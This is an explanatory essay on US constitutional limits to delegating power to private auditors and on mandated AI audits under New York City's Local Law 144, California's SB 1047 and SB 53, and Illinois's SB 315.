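# Mandatory private auditors in US AI law and the limits on delegating public power to them

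## When a private body's work becomes government power: the court rulings from 1936 to 2026

A mandated auditor is a private person or firm that the law requires a company to hire to examine part of its conduct and report on it. Since the 1930s, for example, federal securities law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have independent accountants certify their accounts. Lawmakers began applying the idea to artificial intelligence in 2021. New York City requires an outside audit of automated hiring tools, Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits of the companies that train the largest AI models, and members of Congress have proposed licensed private verifiers.

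Such an auditor sits a little awkwardly in constitutional law. The company and the auditor are both private, yet they deal with each other because a government ordered it, and in some schemes the auditor's verdict settles what the company may do next. How much public power the auditor holds depends on what the auditor decides and on what follows from the decision. Five degrees are worth separating, from least to most:

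1. Reporting facts: the auditor measures or counts something and writes down the result.
2. Judging compliance: the auditor decides whether the company did what a law, or the company's own published rules, required.
3. Judging adequacy: the auditor decides whether the company's safeguards are good enough.
4. Controlling access to the market: the company may not sell or operate without the auditor's approval.
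5. Imposing penalties: the private body itself fines, suspends or sues.

No court has adopted this scale, and a real scheme can fit more than one point on it. For example, an auditor who judges adequacy without a written standard comes close to making rules, because companies audited later can infer from each verdict what will pass.

The private nondelegation doctrine bars the federal government from giving a private party governmental authority that nobody supervises, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). Under the doctrine's subordination test, a private party may help the government only if it works under a federal agency that has "authority and surveillance" over its activities. The public nondelegation doctrine is a separate rule about what Congress may hand to an agency. It requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible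 principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has applied this requirement leniently, upholding even an instruction to set "fair and equitable" prices. A scheme that uses both an agency and a private body can therefore face two challenges, one to the power given to the agency and one to the power given to the private body.

### Coal prices and telephone subsidies

The subordination test came from two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a federal statute that bound smaller coal producers to the minimum wages and maximum hours that the country's largest producers negotiated with mine workers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private persons whose interests often conflicted with those of others in the same business. It held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

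Congress then amended the act so that regional boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, disapprove or modify them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because a public body now fixed the prices, even though the people on the boards were as self-interested as before.

The Supreme Court's most useful decision for auditors is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises service for people who would otherwise go without. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has a private nonprofit company estimate the fund's expenses and project the carriers' revenues, and uses those figures to set what each carrier owes. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court answered that it is enough if a private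 party's recommendations cannot take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given."

In *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), an appeals court ruling on horseracing, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan identified four reasons for the result in the FCC case: the FCC appointed the company's board and approved its budget; the company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic"; it had to follow the FCC's directives; and the FCC could review its actions *de novo*, without deferring to the first decision.

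On the five-degree scale, the company was reporting facts. The ruling is lenient about how closely the agency must review private work but much less lenient about when that work takes effect. The Court stressed that the projections had no legal or even practical effect until the FCC decided they should. An audit report that goes to a regulator and changes nothing until the regulator acts clearly fits that description. A certificate that a company needs before it may sell does not, because the auditor's decision to sign or refuse takes effect immediately. An audit that the law requires a company to publish is harder to place, because customers and investors can react to it before any official acts, and *Consumers' Research* did not involve that kind of practical effect.

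### The horseracing cases

The litigation that tests the other end of the scale concerns horseracing. In the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, Congress charged a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, with writing and enforcing national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees the Authority. Five of the Authority's nine board members come from outside the industry.

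The Authority may investigate owners, trainers, jockeys and racetracks, issue subpoenas, impose fines and suspensions, and ask a federal court for an injunction. Another private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, investigates doping, brings charges and runs the first round of adjudication. By early June 2026, the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. Anyone the Authority penalises can appeal to an administrative law judge at the FTC, who reviews the case afresh, and can then ask the commissioners to do the same.

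The first dispute was over rulemaking. The original act required the FTC to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute, whatever the FTC thought of its merits. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found the arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, and every appeals court to consider the amended version has accepted it. Texas later pointed out that the FTC, unlike the FCC, neither appoints its private body's board nor approves that body's budget. The Fifth Circuit thought this mattered less than the FTC's final say over the content of the rules.

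The courts split over the Authority's enforcement powers. The Fifth Circuit ruled against those powers in 2024. The Supreme Court put that ruling on hold on 28 October 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2024), and in 2025 sent the case back for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit reached the same result.

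Writing for the court, Duncan reasoned that opening an investigation, searching premises, imposing a sanction and filing a suit are executive functions, and that the Authority can perform each of them without asking the FTC. The Authority's best reply was that the FTC can reverse a sanction at the end. Duncan thought that was too late, because by then the private body has already investigated, searched, charged, tried and fined, and the penalty applies at once unless the judge or the FTC chooses to suspend it.

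Many cases also end without an FTC ruling. Three of the Authority's investigators went to one woman's home to serve notice of an alleged doping violation, and by her account they questioned her in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. She received a $55,000 fine and a four-year ban, appealed, and then settled before the FTC ruled. A veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. The administrative law judge affirmed, and the FTC declined to review the case. Duncan compared the scheme to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards. He argued that the enthusiasts would be the ones enforcing the speed limit. When the Authority sought an injunction, the FTC could not review the decision even afterwards, because Congress gave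 it no part in the Authority's lawsuits.

The Fifth Circuit said the FTC could not cure these problems with a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission first, because Congress had itself divided the work between the two bodies and an agency cannot rewrite a statute. The court noted that the act's provision on deceptive horse sales let the Authority only "recommend" that the FTC bring a case, which showed that Congress knew how to give the Authority a subordinate role when it wanted to. The court drew a similar contrast with the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud but allows the Justice Department to take over or dismiss their suits.

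The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion on 17 December 2025 in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. The form of the lawsuit mattered a great deal, because Oklahoma and its allies had brought a facial challenge, an attack on the statute as written that succeeds only if the law would be invalid in every application. The Sixth Circuit found at least one valid application in the Authority's internal disciplinary cases, where every sanction is subject to review by the administrative law judge and potentially by the FTC. It also thought that the FTC could use its rule-making power to restrain investigations or to require permission before any enforcement action. It left objections to particular searches or subpoenas for a case in which they had actually happened.

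The federal government takes the Sixth Circuit's side. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) used the example of the limit on how often a jockey may strike a horse. The Authority watches a video of the race and finds a violation, then the administrative law judge or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) watches the same video and decides afresh. They argued that the Authority's finding is, in practical effect, a recommendation. They added that the Authority had never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. By then, the FTC had voted 2-0 for a rule requiring the Authority to get the FTC's approval before doing either. The Fifth Circuit later said that a rule of this kind could not save the statute.

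The riding-crop example is a good one, and on a facial challenge it is hard to see how the Fifth Circuit can answer it. Duncan's answer was that the horsemen objected to where the enforcement power lies, however well or badly the Authority uses it. But the example works because the evidence is a recording that the reviewer can easily replay. Review is less useful when only the private body saw the evidence, or when the penalty has already done its damage. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's guide to the litigation, describes a long and costly appeal during which fines and suspensions stay in force. AI audits will also differ in how easily they can be reviewed. An official can recompute a table of hiring rates from the same data, but would struggle to repeat weeks of interviews and tests inside a company.

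The two courts apply the same test, and both accept that a private body may gather facts and advise. They disagree about private bodies that investigate using compulsory powers and impose sanctions that take effect before an official has reviewed them.

The losing side in each case asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. The states' petition arrived on 15 May 2026, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). On 10 and 14 August, the Authority and the government filed petitions against the Fifth Circuit's ruling, and Sauer and colleagues urged the justices to take those two and hold the states' petition until they had decided them. The Court had acted on none of the three by 8 September 2026, when the Congressional Research Service published its summary. A Texas racetrack company filed another petition, listed by the docket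 tracker Supreme Court Report, arguing that the Authority's directors are federal officers whom the government should have appointed. In the meantime, the Fifth Circuit suspended its judgment. A third appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, sided with the Authority in 2024, but the same Supreme Court remand set that judgment aside, and the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again as of July 2026.

### Is there one doctrine at all?

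*The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2023), by Emory University law professor Alexander Volokh, argues that courts have been enforcing a doctrine that does not exist. In Volokh's view, no general federal rule forbids a delegation simply because the recipient is private, and lawyers have combined several separate constitutional objections under one name. One objection is that the branch giving power away kept too little of the decision for itself, which falls under the Constitution's grant of legislative power to Congress. Another is that the recipient is not eligible to hold the power, which falls under the rules on executive officers. A third is that the recipient may use the power unfairly, for instance with a bias against competitors, which falls under the guarantee of due process.

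The older cases support this view. *Carter Coal* rested on due process and emphasized the rivalry between large and small producers. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld a federal tobacco inspection scheme that took effect in a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for it. No agency could overrule that vote, so a strict rule that private parties must be subordinate to an agency would have invalidated the scheme.

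The recent cases are harder to reconcile with Volokh's view. In *Consumers' Research* the Court treated the private company's role as a separate question from the FCC's own discretion, and decided it by asking which of the two was subordinate to the other. The Fifth Circuit's 2026 ruling tests his view more clearly, because the horsemen also raised a due process claim and lost it. The act bars people with financial interests in the regulated horses from the Authority's board, and the challengers had no proof of self-dealing. The court also held that the Authority is not part of the government, so the rules on appointing officers did not apply. It still struck down the enforcement provisions. If Volokh is right, that result needs another legal basis. One could fairly read the decision as a ruling about presidential power, since Duncan repeatedly described the Authority's powers as executive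 and cited cases on the President's control of law enforcement.

If bias is the core problem, strict conflict-of-interest rules solve much of it, and the main worry is an auditor who competes with the company or depends on its fees. Under the subordination view, even an unbiased auditor is unconstitutional if it makes binding decisions that no agency can overrule. The Supreme Court has used the language of both views, so a careful drafter would satisfy both.

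### State and city laws

Most enacted AI audit mandates come from states and cities. The federal doctrine does not directly govern them because it derives from how the US Constitution divides federal power among Congress, the President and the courts. The Supreme Court held in *Dreyer v. Illinois* (1902) that each state decides how far to keep its own branches separate. State and city mandates must instead comply with the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment and the state's own constitution.

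The due process cases concern laws that gave neighbours a say over how others used their property. In *Eubank v. Richmond* (1912), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that required officials to set a building line on a street whenever the owners of two-thirds of the property along it asked for one. The Court objected that some owners could control the property of others with no standard to guide them. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), it struck down a requirement that a home for the elderly poor get written consent from two-thirds of the nearby owners, who could refuse out of selfishness or caprice. But in *Thomas Cusack Co. v. Chicago* (1917), the Court had let neighbours consent to billboards that the city otherwise banned. Lawyers have struggled to reconcile the three rulings. The usual explanation is that the city could have banned billboards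 outright as a nuisance, so the neighbours' consent only relaxed a valid prohibition.

An auditor whose approval a company needs before it can operate somewhat resembles the neighbours in *Roberge*. The resemblance weakens as the legislature specifies what the auditor must check, and weakens further if the company can appeal a refusal to a public official.

State constitutional law varies a good deal. Texas has the most explicit test, from *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997). The legislature had let a private foundation collect assessments from cotton growers to pay for killing the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, and the Texas Supreme Court found the delegation too broad. It told courts to weigh eight questions:

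1. Does a state agency or another branch of government meaningfully review the private body's actions?
2. Do the people affected have adequate representation in its decisions?
3. Does it only make rules, or does it also apply them to individuals?
4. Does it have a financial or other personal interest that may conflict with its public function?
5. Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties?
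6. Is the delegation narrow in duration, extent and subject?
7. Does the private body have special qualifications or training for the task?
8. Did the legislature give it sufficient standards?

The list includes all of Volokh's separate objections, and its first question covers subordination. An expert AI auditor would do well on qualifications. The fourth question would be harder for any auditor that hopes the company will hire it again next year.

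California courts apply a less strict test. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), Alhambra voters had sought an ordinance tying firefighters' pay to the salaries that Los Angeles paid, and the California Supreme Court held that this was not an unlawful delegation. The court required a legislature to settle the fundamental policy itself and provide safeguards to ensure that others carry it out properly. Los Angeles had no reason to overpay its own firefighters, and that was safeguard enough. A law that lets an industry regulate itself can still fail the test. In *Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors* (1971), a California appeals court struck down a forestry statute that had left the logging rules to timber owners.

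The standard test in Illinois comes from *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), a case about an agency. The legislature must identify the persons and activities subject to regulation, the harm it wants to prevent, and the general means of preventing it. This mostly requires clear drafting and does not settle how closely anyone must supervise a private delegate. Illinois courts have nonetheless stopped private groups from exercising public power outright. In *People ex rel. Chicago Dryer Co. v. City of Chicago* (1952), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a statute that forced a city to rename a street if enough owners of property along it petitioned.

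New York law once let the Jockey Club, a private corporation, license the owners, trainers and jockeys who wished to race horses. In *Fink v. Cole* (1951), the state's best-known case on private delegation, the New York Court of Appeals held that the legislature could not give a private club that power. Because the Jockey Club decided who could work in the sport, it falls at the fourth degree of the scale, well above an auditor who calculates a ratio and reports the result.

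## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, 2021 to 2026

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It became law without the mayor's signature. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) published two drafts of the detailed rules, revised both after public comment, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

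### What an employer has to do

The law covers software that employers and employment agencies use to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion, if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limited that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The same résumé-scoring software therefore requires an audit if an employer gives its score more weight than an interview, but not if the employer weighs the two equally.

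For a job based at a New York City office, or a remote job tied to one, an employer using a covered tool has four duties:

1. It must have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit no more than a year before it uses the tool, and must renew the audit every year.
2. It must post a summary on its website before using the tool. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.
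3. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer need not offer one.
4. If its website does not already give the information, it must tell candidates who ask in writing what data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it.

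The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer could owe up to about $547,500 for using one unaudited tool for a year, though the law is unclear about whether the fine applies per tool, per job posting or per applicant.

### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group of applicants. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 42 of 150 women, the selection rates are 80/200 = 0.40 for men and 42/150 = 0.28 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. The auditor repeats this for each race and ethnicity, and for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity.

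Federal employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York's law sets no passing score, so the employer in the example can publish its 0.70 and keep using the tool. DCWP confirmed this in its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), but reminded employers that other laws still prohibit discrimination. The sample audit in DCWP's rules, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

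Tools that score people without selecting them need a slightly different calculation. The auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can hide a large disparity, because employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the audited ratio is still 1.00.

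This auditor reports facts, which is the lowest of the five degrees of public power. It has no real control over market access, because the law requires an audit before an employer uses the tool but accepts any result, so a finding of unfairness cannot keep the tool out of use. If an auditor refuses the job, the employer can hire another.

The calculation leaves the auditor some choices. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and decides whether past applications are enough for a "statistically significant" audit, a term DCWP chose not to define. If they are not enough, the auditor may use test data. DCWP set no standards for that data beyond requiring an explanation of where it came from. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observed that the rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm,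 what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

DCWP defines an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment on all issues within the scope" of the audit. Auditors do not qualify if they have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also do not qualify if, during the audit, they are employed by the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

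The definition does not address the audit fee. The employer, or the vendor that sells the tool, picks and pays the auditor. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, and nobody licenses auditors or can bar them from the business for poor work. An auditor may have worked for the client before if that work did not involve the tool.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024, and found little agreement on what independence meant. Many were auditing companies they already had a relationship with. Some interviewees thought an auditor could also advise the client on fixing problems, while others thought anyone who gave such advice should not be called an auditor. Two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.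 Some employers had done the audit in-house, reasoning that another department was independent enough.

Getting the data was often the hardest part. Vendors usually hold it, but the law places duties only on employers, so auditors had to negotiate with vendors for access. Some auditors guessed applicants' sex or race from their names, which DCWP forbids. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women. Another auditor said it would be possible to "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results" but denied ever doing so. These accounts come from people who agreed to talk, so they don't show how common each practice is.

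### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The employers were a random sample drawn largely from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

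The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but the study cannot show how many of these were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a hiring tool, may use one that falls outside the law's definition, or may have put the report somewhere the students did not look. The students did not submit applications, so they would also have missed notices sent by email. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that do not. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs.

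Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule, although auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. This is rational for some employers, because failing to post an audit risks a modest city fine, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

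Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the published audits they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits, which came from 44 reports, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The number of ratios in each audit helps reconcile this with the earlier finding. A full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations), and one below 0.8 is enough to put it in the 53%. The later collection was also much larger.

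Missing data makes even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. In the earlier example, suppose 50 more applicants did not state their sex. If all were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 42/200 = 0.21 and their ratio about 0.53. If all were women the tool advanced, the rate would be 92/200 = 0.46 and the ratio 1.15. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

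Some of the audits were poor. At least one used randomly generated applicant scores, so it did not measure how the tool treats real applicants.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

DCWP is supposed to catch such problems, but employers do not have to send it their audits, and it keeps no public collection of them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits local government agencies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had the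 expertise it lacked.

The complaint system worked badly too. In a test by the Comptroller's staff, 75% of calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Few real complaints arrived, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software produced their rejection.

Timko and Schmidt describe the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better complaint handling, technical help with reviewing audits, and checks that employers renew them each year.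 It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violators without them, and it did not commit to investigating all the potential violations.

Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, and the law's text supports the Comptroller, at least on going to court. It lets the city's lawyers sue to correct a violation without requiring a complaint first. The weak enforcement therefore seems to have been largely DCWP's choice.

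That choice may be changing. DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. By November 2026, ten months into Levine's tenure, DCWP had gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. Separately, the City Council ordered a study of how these tools affect employees in *Local Law 25* (2026). The new research division could do the searching that DCWP refused to do in 2025. But these measures target employers, and none changes who chooses the auditor.

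### When the audited company chooses the auditor

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has two reasons to be lenient. The company can replace a strict auditor with an easier one next year, and it may buy other services from an auditor it likes. Two practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that broader consulting on responsible AI paid better than the audit itself. An auditor can be lenient without lying, by accepting the client's choice of time period, leaving out a small group, or agreeing to use test data.

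The published New York audits are consistent with this account but do not prove it. Three firms produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and almost every employer with reports for both 2023 and 2024 used the same auditor both years. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. But an honest auditor would leave the same public record if its clients hid their bad results.

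To separate the two, someone has to change how auditors are hired and then check their work. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private environmental auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, the economists took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. It made four changes:

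1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

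This is strong evidence that the usual way of hiring auditors can corrupt even a physical measurement. The experiment tested all four changes together, so it does not show that random assignment alone would fix the problem. Repeating measurements and paying auditors for accuracy may account for much of the effect, and both require a true value to compare with the auditor's answer.

A second auditor with the same applicant data could recompute New York's impact ratio in an afternoon, so the Gujarat system would transfer fairly well to the city if DCWP could get the data from vendors. It would be less likely to change the tools. Gujarat's factories faced a legal limit and a regulator that could punish them for exceeding it, but a New York employer does not violate Local Law 144 by using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5.

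The method works less well for audits that require judgment. If an auditor concludes that a company's safeguards are good enough, a second expert may honestly disagree, and neither answer can be used as the standard for checking the other. A public body could still choose and pay the auditor, which would remove the incentive to please the client, but careless work would be harder to detect.

### Other bills on automated decisions

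A California bill, AB 1018, would go beyond hiring and require independent audits of some automated systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The state Assembly passed it in June 2025. The Senate set it aside that September but could still vote on it in 2026.

The federal AI Civil Rights Act would have independent auditors examine algorithms for discrimination before and after companies put them to use, with reports going to the FTC. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced it in December 2025, and it lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Because it is a federal bill, the private nondelegation doctrine would apply to it directly. Its auditors would have to judge whether an algorithm is likely to cause harm, which takes more discretion than dividing one selection rate by another.

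## Yearly safety audits of AI developers: from SB 1047 to the Illinois law, 2024 to 2026

California legislators wanted auditors to check whether the companies training the largest AI models were taking enough care to prevent a catastrophe, a much harder task than dividing one hiring rate by another, as New York City's auditors do. Their bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, passed both houses in late August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The "critical harms" it aimed to prevent included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

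### The auditor in SB 1047

From 1 January 2026, each developer of such a model would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the bill's safety duties. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents. The audit report would have had to assess the developer's steps to comply and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. It would also have had to identify any violations, recommend improvements and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state attorney general, who could have demanded the full version.

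This was formally a compliance audit, but the developer's duties included taking "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms and not releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing one. To report on those duties, an auditor would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, which is the third of the five degrees of public power.

The state would have supervised the auditors fairly closely. The bill required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding audit rules by January 2027, a year after the first audits fell due. The rules needed approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose members could not hold a financial interest in any company it regulated. The bill also banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped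 at $10 million for related violations. The penalty clause mistakenly cited the developer's duty to publish the report, evidently in place of the ban on misrepresentation. The error probably would not have mattered, because the clause separately covered intentional violations of the other paragraphs.

An earlier draft gave the auditor much more power. The amendments set out in *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have barred developers from using or releasing a covered model from 2028 without an auditor's certificate of compliance. That requirement would have given auditors control over access to the market, the fourth degree. A new state office under a five-member board would have accredited the auditors for three years at a time. The committee wrote that the bill did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime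 for AI", which was true only in that a private firm, rather than the state, would have issued the licence. By August the legislature had replaced the certificate with a report, dropped the accreditation and brought the first audits forward by two years.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for reasons unrelated to audits. In his veto message, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) quotes, he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security".

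### Audits drop out of the California and New York laws

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended third-party assessments. By then Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was carrying a narrower bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that the committee added yearly audits to the bill that July. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, and would have checked only whether a developer followed its own safety protocol.

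The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom approved on 29 September, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, but does not require them to have it audited. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has no audit requirement either, according to the law firm Cooley.

Lawmakers also removed audits from two other California bills, one on companion chatbots and one on AI in health care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) concluded in July 2026 that the main obstacle was the absence of a state framework rather than a lack of interest. California had not established who may conduct an audit, what standards auditors must apply, or how to hold them accountable.

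### What Illinois requires

Illinois enacted its law without such a framework. SB 315 passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to a news report from that day, Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), and a law firm memo, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

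Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Akerman estimates that there are perhaps a dozen. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The catastrophic risks covered are those of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a nerve agent or escaped its developer's control.

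A developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor still has the incentive to be lenient that distorted pollution readings in Gujarat.

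Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may make them read it on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible precautions for documents about, say, how a company protects its models from theft, though they would make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later. The auditor's report must contain:

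1. whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's requirements on frameworks, disclosure and audits;
2. any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
4. the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
5. the method and the kinds of information reviewed;
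6. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them. It may keep them in place even if officials ask for access to the report. The state therefore gets less access than it would have under SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general read the full report. Illinois officials might still obtain an unredacted report in a lawsuit. The act's drafters seem to have foreseen this, because they exempted unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests.

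A developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if it skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The act sets no penalty for auditors, even for a false report, though ordinary fraud law would apply to them.

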